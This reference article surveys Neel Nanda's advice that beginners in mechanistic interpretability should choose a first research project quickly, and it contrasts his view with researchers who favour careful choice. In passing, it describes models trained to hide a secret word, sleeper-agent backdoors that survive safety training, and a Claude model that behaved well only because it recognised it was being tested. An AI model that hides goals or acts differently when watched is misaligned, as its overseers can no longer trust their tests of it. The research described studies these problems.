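# Neel Nanda's advice not to agonize over choosing a first research project

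## What Nanda tells newcomers

Neel Nanda advises people starting out in AI research to pick a first project quickly, get to work on it, and change course if it goes badly. Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and since 2022 he has given this advice in several free online guides for people who want to enter that field. The advice applies to the first project, which a beginner does in order to learn. He recommends much more care with later projects, which researchers take on for their results.

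### Nanda, his field and MATS

Training a language model sets the values of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. The model turns a prompt into an answer by doing simple arithmetic with those numbers, and the intermediate results are its activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all these numbers, but nobody knows what most of them mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand a model by using these internals. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, Nanda described the field as the opposite of most machine learning, where people look at a model's output and ask whether it is good.

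For example, in one of his early results, Nanda studied the weights of a model that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) until he could see how it did the sums. The model was using Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves, though nobody had taught it to.

Nanda came to the field through the work of Chris Olah, who later became his boss at the AI company Anthropic. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to do research rather than run anything, and took over the team when its lead stepped down. Wiblin also tells a story relevant to the advice, about how Nanda once set himself the goal of writing a blog post every day for a month to overcome paralysing perfectionism. Nanda was still at DeepMind in October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*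 (2026) reported his disagreement with another researcher over how readable a model's individual neurons are.

Much of the advice depends on the idea of research taste, by which Nanda means the intuitions and judgment that guide open-ended research decisions, such as whether an odd result is worth pursuing. The best-known of these decisions is which problem to work on, and he thinks it is one of the last that people learn to make well.

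Many of the newcomers Nanda writes for hope to join MATS, a non-profit that runs a funded 12-week fellowship. Working researchers mentor the fellows in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), security and governance. About 50 people have come through Nanda's part of the program, according to his MATS profile.

In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, Nanda asked each applicant for one 2025 intake to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on a mechanistic interpretability problem of their choice and to send him a write-up. He also supplied a list of recommended problems. About 32 applicants would then get five weeks of paid online work, ending in a two-week project in pairs, and the eight or so with the best projects would write a paper under him. Because the project helps decide who advances, the choice of problem has stakes for these applicants that it lacks for someone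 learning alone.

### The 200 open problems

In December 2022 Nanda published concrete steps for getting started in the field. He wrote that once readers had learned the basics, they could replicate a paper and build on it, read around the literature, or take on an open problem. For readers who chose an open problem, he had compiled *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that sorts problems by area and grades them by difficulty, with A the easiest.

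Nanda expected some readers to struggle to choose among the two hundred problems. He wrote that it is easy to be a perfectionist and stress about finding the best problem, but that this is "not the right thing to optimise for". He advised readers to pick one that excited them, and said they could switch to another if it proved too hard, too easy or too boring. He told them to aim to learn and have fun, because important original research is very hard to do on a first attempt without a mentor.

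Nanda suggested that those who still could not decide pick their five favourite problems, spend a day or two on each, and keep the one they liked best. This takes five to ten days, about as long as a nervous beginner might spend comparing options, and lets them try the problems instead of guessing which would suit them. He noted that this only works for problems that need little setup, but he thought the others made bad first problems anyway. Readers who found the list overwhelming could go back to the first route and build on a paper.

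The 2022 advice was never simply to pick anything. Nanda told beginners to stay with problems graded A or B and to use small models. A newcomer's sense of what ought to be easy is so far off, he warned, that they should look for a problem that seems *really* easy and move on to a harder one if it turns out to be so. So the beginner chooses fast, but from a range that somebody with experience has already narrowed. (He added that many people need the opposite encouragement, and that nobody has to be an expert or especially brilliant to begin.)

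He then compressed the guide for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. He urged participants not to get "paralysed by choice" but to read the overview of the 200 problems, skim the posts that appealed to them, and work on whatever stood out. In one suggested project, which needed very little code, participants could look through the passages of text that most strongly activate a single neuron in a language model, guess what the neuron responds to, and test the guess by typing in their own passages. In his view, someone who spent the whole weekend learning and finished nothing would still have had a great hackathon.

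Nanda continued to suggest problems in early 2025, when *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* pointed applicants to newer questions, such as how models reason at length before answering. He noted that some models that do this were now small enough for a newcomer to study.

### From a perfectionist's mistake to a missing skill

By the spring of 2025, Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers and begun a series of posts on how research gets done. The first, *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), dated 26 April, divides research into four stages, starting with ideation, in which a researcher chooses a problem. Although he now described this choice as crucial, rather than telling people not to stress about it, his advice to beginners hardly changed. For a first project or two, he advised them to rely on a mentor for the problem and read only a few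 key papers. Without a mentor, they could replicate a published result and extend it.

The second post, *My Research Process*, was about working habits. Nanda told researchers to be ruthless about dropping weak directions, but warned that people who switch all the time learn nothing.

The third, in May 2025, was about research taste, and it gave a new reason for the advice. The 2022 guide had described fretting over the best problem as a perfectionist's mistake. Nanda now described choosing well as a skill that beginners do not yet have and cannot rush. Taste comes from seeing how research turns out, and it can take months to learn whether an idea was good. He wrote that it is normal to feel you have no taste at the start, and that trying to force it early can do harm. On this view, a month of agonising helps very little, because a beginner cannot yet tell the good options from the bad.

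Nanda gave this advice most bluntly in September 2025, in a long guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher. He wrote that people often get hung up on finding the "best" project and added, "Sadly, that's not going to happen." He advised them to do something and see what happens, and not to get attached to a first project, because it "was probably badly chosen". When a task seems to require taste, he recommended that they "cheat" by extending an existing paper or asking a mentor for a problem.

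The guide includes a short list of starter projects. One builds on a paper which found that a single direction in a model's activations governs whether the model refuses a request. Repeating the finding on a different model is easy, because the beginner can reuse the original data. Looking for a similar direction behind some other concept is harder. In another project, the beginner tries as many methods as possible to extract a secret word from models that a researcher has trained to hide it.

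### A reader asks how long to spend choosing

In a comment on the 2025 guide, a recent graduate starting AI safety research alone asked about what they called "Stage 0": whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research agenda before learning the basics of any one field. The worry was reasonable, since everything they went on to learn would depend on the choice. But the guide deals with the smaller question of choosing a first project, which may take less than a week, whereas an agenda can take years.

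Nanda said the common trap was to obsess over the optimal thing to do and forget to do anything. He said he was a big fan of exploring options, but that one of the best ways to explore was to start learning the basics of one. Many of his MATS applicants are new to the field and try it out by spending a weekend on a small project. He expected this to teach them more about whether they want to do the work than a lot of reading and thinking would.

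He also conceded that "that's a different matter" if the reader cared less about personal fit than about theories of change (accounts of how research would lead to its intended outcome), and that trying things out would then help less. Someone can learn from a weekend of experiments whether they enjoy interpretability and have some knack for it, but they will learn almost nothing about whether it will make advanced AI safer, which is the reason many of these readers are interested in the field. To answer that question, Nanda suggested understanding the key recent papers in each subfield. In the guide itself, he tells people who come for safety reasons to check whether a more neglected area appeals to them, such as AI control (keeping a model that may be untrustworthy from doing damage) or scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people cannot easily check).

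The graduate welcomed the advice and described a habit of following links from article to article, changing their mind about what to work on with each new one. They said they got less done and learned less that way than they would have if they had just tried something.

Another reader asked how a beginner could tell, before running any experiments, whether a question would lead to something new or only confirm the obvious. Nanda answered that this was a matter of research taste, and he recommended that beginners start by "just not caring" and learning how to do anything at all.

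### What changed between 2022 and 2025

In all of these texts, Nanda's core advice is that the first project is for learning, that worrying about its quality gets in the way, and that a beginner loses little by switching to another. His guidance on how to start has changed. In 2022 beginners had a large catalogue of problems and a few tips on picking from it. The 2025 guide sets out stages, with at most a month on the basics, then a few weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, and only then anything longer. The "first project" has in effect become several small ones, much like the old suggestion to try five problems for a day or two each.

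Nanda also came to trust excitement less. In 2022 it was his main test for choosing a problem. By 2025 he was still happy for beginners to play with whatever interested them, but he asked for projects with a clear scope and warned that novices tend to form strong convictions about ideas well before they can recognise bad ones. He thought this did little harm early on, and wrote that it is often a good lesson to chase an idea that seems certain to be great and find out that it is wrong.

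Meanwhile, the catalogue became dated. By September 2025, Nanda counted two kinds of work he had recommended for the hackathon among the field's past fads. One was the study of toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, which includes his own work on modular addition. The other was the search for circuits, the parts of a model that together carry out some task, although he still thought its techniques were worth learning. A beginner who took his advice in 2023 could therefore easily have chosen a problem he would later advise against. Nanda says beginners should not worry about fads in their throwaway projects, but the same problem would have been a poor foundation for several years of research.

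At the end of the May 2025 post, Nanda promised that the next one would come soon and would be about choosing a research problem. In early 2026 the *How I Think About My Research Process* sequence had four posts, the fourth about writing papers, and the promised post seems not to have come out since. The September guide includes part of what it might have covered. There, Nanda tells people who have finished their throwaway projects to block out an hour, write down at least 20 ideas, and ask a mentor or collaborators to rate them.

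Nanda does not seem to have restated the advice in 2026, so the September 2025 guide appears to be his latest word to beginners. His last major statement on picking problems was for a different readership. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which he published with seven co-authors in December 2025, describes their own team at DeepMind as now choosing its problems "carefully". The arrangements for newcomers stayed much the same. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on an academic mailing list, advertised another five weeks of exploration for about 32 people, starting in February 2026.

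## Why he thinks the first choice matters little

Nanda starts from the premise that people learn skills by trying something, finding out how it went and adjusting, so they improve fastest when feedback comes soonest. His September 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, sorts a researcher's skills by the length of their feedback loop, which is the time between making a decision and finding out whether it was a good one.

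| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Deciding which experiment to run next; knowing when to pivot (drop a project or line of attack for another); spotting a bad idea without doing the project |
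| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

In a month of full-time work, a beginner might find out hundreds of times whether their code works, three times whether they were right to drop a project, and never whether they had chosen a good question. Nanda therefore advises people to start with the skills that give fast feedback, and choosing a good project is the skill that gives the slowest.

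Nanda also argues that a beginner can practise the fast skills on almost any workable project. Someone who spends an afternoon finding a bug learns much the same lesson whether the research question was important or trivial. In *My Research Process*, he wrote that decisions can be very low stakes for beginners, because the value of what they do is "dominated by the learning value". If they choose badly, they learn from it and choose better next time.

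Nanda's argument depends on both halves. If a bad choice ruined a beginner's training, beginners' tendency to choose badly would be a reason to worry more. The second half is true only within limits, because a project that takes weeks to set up gives little practice at running experiments. How well it holds also depends on the field. Nanda was writing about mechanistic interpretability, where a simple experiment on a small model takes minutes, and he hoped the advice would be useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops. A biologist whose experiments each take three months can't try several problems in two weeks.

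### Taste as a network that needs data

Nanda compares research taste to a neural network in training. A new network gives useless answers and improves only as training adjusts its weights over many varied examples. For researchers, the examples are research projects and how they turned out, and researchers get very few of them. Chris Olah had made the same point in a rough note, *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), where he wrote that ideas often take months to test, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year.

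Nanda compares learning from a mentor to supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. He says learning from one's own projects is more like reinforcement learning, in which the network gets a reward that doesn't show which of its actions earned it. After a failed project, a researcher may not know whether the idea was bad, the execution was poor or they were unlucky, so Nanda tells people to write down what they expect to happen and check later.

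The comparison leaves out that people can also learn by reading. Nanda counts knowledge of a field as part of taste, and thinks people can learn that part fairly easily from papers and conversations. So a month of reading would help a beginner choose a little better, but it would do much less to improve their intuitions about which ideas will work.

In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda says that taste is slow to learn but quick to use, and he describes his main role as lending his own taste to the people he supervises. An experienced researcher can pick out the promising ideas from a list in a few minutes, which is why Nanda's advice to "cheat" makes sense for a beginner.

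His students are some evidence that this works. In one MATS cohort, five of his eight scholars had little experience of interpretability, and he says all his recent scholars have published a paper at a top machine-learning conference. But they had passed two rounds of selection, and they each had a partner and met him for an hour and a half a week. Their success shows what very promising beginners can do when they rely on a mentor's research taste, and most beginners are less carefully selected and less well supervised.

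### Which projects are workable

A beginner who repeats a published result knows roughly what they should find, so they can tell quickly when something has gone wrong. They also know that the question has an answer. Nanda suggests, for example, starting with the paper *Geometry of Truth*, which used probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to tell true statements from false ones. The beginner trains the same kind of probe on a newer model, tests it in more interesting settings and tries to make it fail.

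Other starter projects are more open-ended. For example, researchers have found that training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. Nanda suggests playing with these models and trying to understand what happened. He wants beginners to do some projects like this because they tend to be unfamiliar with open-ended work and feel that they ought to have a plan. In his experience, researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what the plan should be.

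In 2022 he also warned against being too ambitious, and in 2025 he added that beginners should avoid papers that are highly technical or need a lot of computing power. For example, he advises them against training cross-layer transcoders, networks that approximate a model's internal computation in a more readable form. This follows from the feedback-loop argument, since someone who waits two days for each training run gets very little practice.

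A commenter on the guide agreed that long runs limit how many experiments a beginner can fit into a sprint, but pointed out that industry employers prize experience with large clusters of chips. A beginner who follows Nanda's rule will put off getting that experience.

Nanda thinks it matters a good deal that a beginner's first project is small and needs few resources, but that the choice among such projects matters little.

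### From the basics to longer projects

Nanda allows a month for the basics, or about 200 hours of work, and lets part-timers take longer. In that time, beginners code a small language model from scratch and learn the field's main techniques and software. He tells them to move on before they feel finished, because people with an academic bent often spend months reading papers before they write any code.

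Beginners next spend two to four weeks on throwaway mini-projects. At one to five days each, they could finish between two and about 20. They concentrate on exploring a problem and testing hypotheses, and Nanda tells them not to worry yet about having good ideas or writing up the results.

After each mini-project, beginners spend at least an hour on a post-mortem, going over what they tried, what worked, what mistakes they made and what they would do differently. This step improves their research taste more than any other part of the procedure. A beginner who skips it still gets practice at running experiments, but learns less from each of the few examples they have of how an idea turned out.

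After that, the beginner works in sprints of one to two weeks and starts to practise coming up with ideas and writing up results. At the end of each sprint they do another post-mortem and decide whether to continue. Nanda says they should pivot by default unless the project seems truly promising. A project becomes long only if they decide to continue it several times, so they don't have to predict at the start that it will be good.

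Nanda's part of MATS is structured similarly, with mini-projects of several days before the two-week sprint. The median participant rated the online phase 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time, though participants had worked hard to get in, which may have inflated their ratings.

### When to stop

Nanda says beginners who have learned nothing in two hours should try another approach to the same problem. If two or three approaches have been dead ends, he says it is fine to pick another problem. A beginner following these rules would spend about four to six hours on a hopeless problem.

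He is more patient with the longer projects that come later. He suggests trying a new approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering a pivot after two days. He also recommends stopping every hour or two to check for progress, since researchers easily get absorbed in a single odd result.

All these rules depend on whether the researcher is still learning. An experiment that rules out an explanation counts as learning, even if the result is disappointing. Nanda also advises people to ask early on how they could find out as fast as possible that a direction is doomed. They can then run a quick, rough experiment to test the assumption that the whole project depends on.

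But a beginner who moves on at the first difficulty never learns how to get unstuck, which is one of the skills they are there to practise. Nanda suggests reading the model's output, changing the prompt, looking through the data, or setting a five-minute timer and brainstorming what could be happening. He accepts that different people need different advice, since some can't let go of a failing project while others never start a project. He tells readers to work out which group they are in and ignore the advice that doesn't apply to them.

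### A worked example

The numbers below are this reference's illustration, not Nanda's. Suppose the quality of project ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the average idea. One beginner writes down 20 ideas and picks the one that seems best just by thinking about them. Another takes five ideas at random, tries each for a day or two, as Nanda suggested in 2022, and keeps the best.

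With perfect judgment, the best of 20 ideas would on average be 1.87 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the best of five would be 1.16 better. With imperfect judgment, people get only a fraction of this gain, equal to the correlation between their judgment and the true quality. (A correlation of 0 is pure guesswork and 1 is perfect.) Let the correlation be 0.2 for judgment at a desk and 0.8 after a trial:

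- Picking from 20 at a desk gains 0.2 × 1.87 ≈ 0.37 standard deviations.
- Trying five gains 0.8 × 1.16 ≈ 0.93 standard deviations.

Desk judgment does better than the trials only if its correlation is above about 0.5. If its correlation is 0.2, the trials' correlation only has to be above about 0.32 for them to do better.

A beginner can also use their weak judgment to cut the 20 ideas to five and then try those five, which gains them about 1.15, so a little thought before starting does help. They can gain about as much without any trials by taking a mentor's favourite. If the mentor's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, the gain is 1.12.

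The calculation leaves out the time the trials take. The first beginner could choose in an hour and spend those days on the project itself, but someone who would otherwise agonise for a month saves time by running the trials. The calculation also leaves out what people learn during the trials, and for Nanda learning is the whole purpose of a first project.

The figure of 0.8 is also generous if quality means importance, because a two-day trial mainly tests whether a problem is workable.

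Trying out research ideas has become much quicker since Nanda wrote the guide. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) describes giving an AI agent an idea and getting back a finished paper. He says these papers are often rather boring, but would once have been respectable first papers for a PhD student. A beginner could have agents try all five ideas at once, and would learn something about the ideas but get no practice at running experiments.

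That practice may be less useful now that AI can do more of the work. In 2025 Nanda already wanted beginners to use AI heavily for research code, though he told them to try writing the code themselves when learning a new software library. Togelius argues that people need more understanding as agents do more of the work, because they have to guide the agents, and that it is hard to separate understanding from skills. If he is right, beginners still have reason to do some experiments by hand.

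### Practising the choice without doing the project

Nanda tells beginners not to worry about taste, but he wants them to acquire it eventually. Olah suggests several exercises that give quicker feedback than a project. The feedback is less reliable, but a researcher can get orders of magnitude more of it.

In the first exercise, the researcher lists ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they disagree about. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah called this exercise probably the most useful. Nanda, who credits Olah for the inspiration, adds that the researcher should rate the ideas privately before seeing the mentor's scores. He also suggests reading a paper's introduction, predicting its methods and results, and then reading on.

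Another of Olah's exercises is to watch what happens when other people try an idea the researcher also had. Anyone who brainstorms regularly has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue. Seeing somebody else publish one of them can be painful, but it gives the researcher evidence about whether the idea was good without having to pursue it themselves. Olah also recommends interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people took up important questions that their contemporaries ignored.

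A mentor's rating only approximates the truth, and Nanda warns that many mentors have poor taste. When Olah asked for suggestions on Twitter, the researcher Christian Szegedy replied that most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. In Olah's last exercise, which is a partial safeguard, researchers ask where their own community's taste has been wrong in the past few years and try to make the best case for a rival school.

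Olah also describes the mistake that worries Nanda, which is trying to pick the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work. Olah suggests helping with somebody else's project or doing short projects of one's own.

### Similar advice from other researchers

In *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, Morris (2026) tells beginners in machine learning that the exact topic doesn't matter much. But he warns them against topics that have been popular for less than six months, because the field's fundamental ideas change slowly. Nanda is less strict than Morris with beginners about fads.

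A researcher near the end of a PhD in AI governance (the study of how institutions should manage AI) reached a similar view from very different work. Writing for people in their first couple of years, they recommended a "lean startup" approach. Startup founders expect most of their ideas to be bad, so they test a minimal version on customers and change course. The researcher estimated that 80 to 100% of a new researcher's project ideas are bad too, and advised writing down at least ten and asking someone senior to rank the best few.

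Their main example came from 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and many AI researchers reacted angrily on Twitter. The PhD student dropped their plans for the day to collect and sort the tweets. Colleagues were surprisingly excited by the result, so the student expanded it into what became a case study for the PhD.

Nanda's beginners get feedback from experiments, which show them whether they are still learning, while the governance researcher looked for signs that other people were interested. Relying on interest suits a field with few quick experiments, but interest is an imperfect guide to quality. The researcher acknowledged this, citing a paper that got a lukewarm response in an early version but that people liked once they saw a full draft.

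Readers of the post disagreed about how bad beginners' ideas are. One objected that some young researchers have great ideas and shouldn't defer to their seniors. Another replied that over 95% of new AI PhD students at Berkeley have bad ideas in the post's sense, often because they don't know the existing work or lack hands-on experience. The figure was an estimate from experience, but it fits Nanda's account of why beginners choose badly.

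The first reader answered that several years of training can replace a good question with a worse one. They suspected that quantum computing arrived decades late because senior physicists taught students that questions about the foundations of quantum mechanics were a waste of time. This is a serious objection to deferring for a whole PhD, but a much weaker one to borrowing a problem for a week.

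## The case for choosing carefully

The best-known arguments for careful choice are about how a scientist should spend several years, or a whole career. Richard Hamming, a mathematician known for inventing error-correcting codes, made one of them in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. At Bell Labs he had worked with people who did great science and others who seemed just as clever but didn't, and he wanted to know what made the difference. Part of his answer was that someone who doesn't work on important problems is unlikely to do important work. He thought the average scientist spent almost all their time on problems they didn't consider important.

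Hamming tried this idea on some chemists he ate lunch with. He asked them what the important problems in their field were, which of these they were working on, and why they were working on anything else. Months later, one of the chemists told him he had thought about the question all summer and was glad he had, though it hadn't changed his research. Hamming noted that this man soon became head of his department, while the others never became well known. The story is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the chemist who succeeded had kept working on the same problems.

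Hamming counted a problem as important only if somebody had a way to attack it, so he excluded time travel, even though it would have enormous consequences. He said great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one. He also set aside Friday afternoons to think about large questions. A beginner could copy this habit and still run experiments for the rest of the week. But they would rarely notice that a problem had become easier to attack, because they don't yet know the field's methods well enough.

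### Three months before committing

Uri Alon's *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009) gives advice that sounds like the opposite of Nanda's. New students and postdocs in his biology lab may not commit to a problem for their first three months. They spend that time reading, discussing and planning, even if they are tempted to start. The lab then celebrates the start of their research.

Alon argues that a typical project takes years even if it looks like it will take months, so people who take the first problem that comes to mind often end up frustrated and bitter. He thinks a week spent choosing can save months or years later. He accepts that some people can't wait, particularly when money is short and a grant deadline is near.

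Alon compares problems by how feasible they are and how much new knowledge they would bring. He crosses out any problem that is worse than another on both counts. The choice among the rest depends on the researcher's career stage. He says a beginning graduate student needs an easy problem, because early success builds confidence, and can then take on a more interesting one. Postdocs are short of time, so they need a problem that is both feasible and interesting. New lab heads might look for a grand challenge they can divide into many smaller projects.

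Alon and Nanda recommend much the same kind of first problem but disagree about how long to spend looking for it. The length of the projects explains most of this disagreement. A student who takes three months to choose a three-year project spends a twelfth as long choosing as working. The same proportion would be a little over three hours for a five-day mini-project and most of a day for a two-week sprint, which is short enough to be consistent with Nanda's advice not to agonise.

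Alon also wants students to use the three months to find out what interests them, rather than what interests the people around them. He suggests asking which problem they would work on if they were the only person on Earth. He trusts questions that someone has kept coming back to for months or years more than ideas from the past few days. This partly addresses Nanda's worry that novices become convinced of bad ideas, because a brief enthusiasm would fade before the student could act on it. But an idea can also last for years because nobody has tested it, and a newcomer to a field has had little time to collect questions about it.

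Alon expects projects to go wrong even after three months of planning. In a period he calls "the cloud", experiments stop working and the assumptions behind them seem false. Researchers in the cloud sometimes notice a different problem, and he encourages them to switch to it if it is more interesting and more feasible.

The bioengineer Michael Fischbach wants people to choose research problems slowly. He and his late mentor, Christopher Walsh, developed a course on the subject, and in 2024 the journal *Cell* published Fischbach's essay *Problem choice and decision trees in science and engineering*. According to Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), Fischbach thinks people usually rush the choice, and he encourages his students to brainstorm for months. He calls spending more time on the choice his "main thesis, more than anything else".

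Fischbach and Nanda both think people can learn to choose well, but they disagree about how. Fischbach teaches the skill directly. His students write ideas down early, because he thinks a blank page paralyses people, and then work through prompts, such as how to improve an existing process. They also discuss their ideas with others, who may see traps they have missed. Nanda thinks people acquire most of this skill by seeing how projects turn out, which students can't do while still brainstorming. Fischbach reports that his students value the slower process, partly because they have seen rushed graduate projects go badly, but this is a teacher's account of his own course and doesn't show that they later chose better problems.

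Fischbach warns against choosing a problem just because it is easy. That is sensible advice for someone about to spend five years on a PhD, but Alon and Nanda would both tell a beginner to look for an easy problem first.

### Ideas or execution

In alignment research, experiments are often so quick that people can choose a project partly by starting it. In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview about his work at Anthropic, Ethan Perez describes two ways of choosing. Working top-down, he starts with a problem he wants to solve and looks for an approach. He also works bottom-up, pursuing a technique or result that seems promising and working out along the way what problem it might help with. For example, he once woke up with an idea for a question that might reveal whether a model knew it was being tested, and tried it on some models.

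After about a day of experiments like these, Perez writes up the results and the motivation and asks other researchers what they think. For more developed ideas, he circulates a two-page plan. He says the most useful criticism at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded. Asking for feedback is a quick way to be careful, and beginners can do it too if they know anyone to ask. Perez warns that a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for junior researchers unless they have a mentor who can tell them whether their general direction makes sense.

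Perez also gives a reason to be wary of switching. Every project has overhead, such as reading the relevant papers, going to meetings and learning the code, and this takes new researchers longer. He estimates that a first-time researcher achieves close to nothing by working 20 hours a week on a project, and gets about 10 useful hours from working 30. So someone who split a 40-hour week between two projects would achieve almost nothing on either, and someone who kept changing projects would have to keep repeating the overhead. Nanda's mini-projects avoid most of this problem because they need little setup and are mainly for learning. The overhead matters more in longer projects, where Nanda still tells beginners to pivot by default.

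Perez's view is nevertheless closer to Nanda's than to Alon's. He used to spend a month reading before he chose a project. Now he skims the existing work and reads more only if it is relevant. He has seen many junior alignment researchers spend a month reading, find a good criticism of every idea, and get discouraged. He would rather they tried something plausible and improved its direction as they went.

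One reader of the interview said they wouldn't hold Perez up as an example of choosing good projects. They argued that starting from whatever is quick and whatever other people are discussing should reliably produce publications, but that somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway. Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects. He guessed that he and the reader disagreed partly about whether alignment is short of good ideas or of people to carry them out. If some existing agendas are promising and few people are working on them, a fast researcher might double the amount of good work on one. Perez agreed that his approach is wrong if the existing agendas are poor.

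This dispute is about the value of the results, so it matters little for a throwaway project but a great deal for later work. Someone who learned research by extending other people's papers may find it natural to continue, and if the reader is right, that habit would waste much of their career.

Perez makes an exception for conceptual work, where the difficulty is deciding what would be worth showing. His colleague Evan Hubinger once spent a week thinking about which "model organisms" to build, meaning models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault they can study. That week helped lead to their sleeper agents paper, which found that safety training sometimes fails to remove a model's hidden behaviour.

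Careful thought doesn't always lead so quickly to a good project. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe starting in an early MATS cohort under the theorist John Wentworth. They set aside the first week to choose a project and spent the first day just on strategies for having good ideas. They chose to look for a general method of turning intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into precise mathematical ones. After some reading and a conversation with another researcher, they decided the project was bad and began choosing again. They had lost little time, which supports checking an idea before building on it. But they found the flaw by reading and talking about one particular project, and the day spent on strategy had not kept them from choosing it.

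MATS has also required fellows to justify their projects in writing. In *Research Plan* (2024), it asked that year's summer cohort to write two to five pages on the danger from advanced AI that the project addressed, how the work might reduce it, and what the fellow would do. Plans were scored out of 100, with 40 points for the theory of change, 20 for the account of the danger and 40 for the planned activities. The exercise was meant to make fellows examine their project's importance to alignment and to prepare them to apply for grants.

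MATS staff wanted a serious case for each project, but they expected the plan to take only five to eight hours and wrote that it shouldn't get in the way of research. Fellows chose their projects in consultation with a mentor, whose opinion still counted most in deciding who would stay on for an extension. One weakness of such a plan is that someone who already has a project can usually think of a story about why it matters.

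### Where Nanda himself wants care

Once beginners have finished their mini-projects, Nanda wants them to avoid fads. In his 2025 guide, a fad is a topic that many researchers take up for about a year, with some success, until its limits become clear and they turn to something else. Newcomers who catch up by reading older papers may not realise that the field has moved on.

Nanda no longer recommends studying toy models, his own early subject. He thinks researchers have basically established that such models can sometimes be understood, and he doubts that more detailed findings about them will apply to real models. He objects to work on circuits because researchers often had nothing further to do once they had found one. He now wants people to use a circuit to discover something less obvious about the model.

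He also criticises the more recent fad of papers offering small refinements or simple demonstrations of sparse autoencoders, though he admits that this criticism is more controversial. He was involved in some of these papers himself. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a model's activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. He still recommends them as a tool, but thinks a project needs a better motivation than seeing what happens when they are applied to a new task.

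Nanda's team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his co-authors say they made significant tactical errors. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations from a few features, but they couldn't say what a better score would let anyone do. They learned more by trying the technique on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong.

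These were some of the most experienced people in the field, so even researchers with good taste can evidently make serious mistakes. The episode is a good reason to choose carefully when a project will occupy a whole team for months. It also suggests that researchers with good taste still need quick feedback, which Nanda wants beginners to have.

The team's remedy is to test research on a proxy task, an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress towards the real goal, which they call the project's North Star. In one of their examples, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers altered its activations to weaken this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

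Someone planning a project on this problem would begin with a theory of change, in this case that people need to be able to test whether future models are safe. Their North Star would be to stop models behaving differently when tested. They can't experiment on future models, so their proxy task would be to find a behaviour in a current model that depends on recognising a test, and try to suppress it. The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would fail this check, even if it scored well.

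Researchers can also start from curiosity. For this, the team recommends a "robustly useful setting", where interesting phenomena are likely to turn up, and a fixed period of exploration, which they set at two weeks. At the end, they look for a proxy task to validate what they have found, and move on if they can't find one. Nanda recommends similar sprints to learners, but a beginner can justify another sprint by what they are learning, while the team wants evidence that the work will help with advanced AI before continuing.

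Some readers objected to choosing research this way. One argued that thinking about theories of change draws people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. They thought it nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. They said Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them, and asked what would have happened if the two had only considered plans that would work within ten years.

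The examples of Newton and Darwin are a good reason not to require a theory of change for every project. They are less helpful as a guide to choosing one, because the many curious scientists who found nothing have been forgotten. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers. The team does leave room for curiosity, but its two-week limit would be too short for work like Darwin's.

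A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, raises another objection, that a useful method may not provide any understanding. For instance, researchers can train a system to answer questions about a model's activations, and its answers may be helpful without explaining how the model works. Nanda and his co-authors reply to a similar concern that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives people could predict which small change to the prompt would stop the deception, then test that prediction.

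### When a beginner's choice is judged

Most of these people are giving advice for different stages of a career, so a beginner could follow Nanda now and Hamming in a few years. Nanda's own MATS application is harder to reconcile with his advice, because a newcomer's choice of problem counts towards the assessment. He looks for good taste, which he explains as "choosing interesting problems and making good decisions", as well as clear writing, technical skill, scepticism and other qualities.

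Nanda tells beginners not to worry about taste, but he gives applicants credit for having it. His ideal application teaches him something new. He is more excited by problems that match his current interests, which have moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely towards studying their high-level behaviour and putting interpretability to practical use. An applicant who took his advice about "just not caring" literally and picked a toy model from the 2022 list could therefore hurt their chances.

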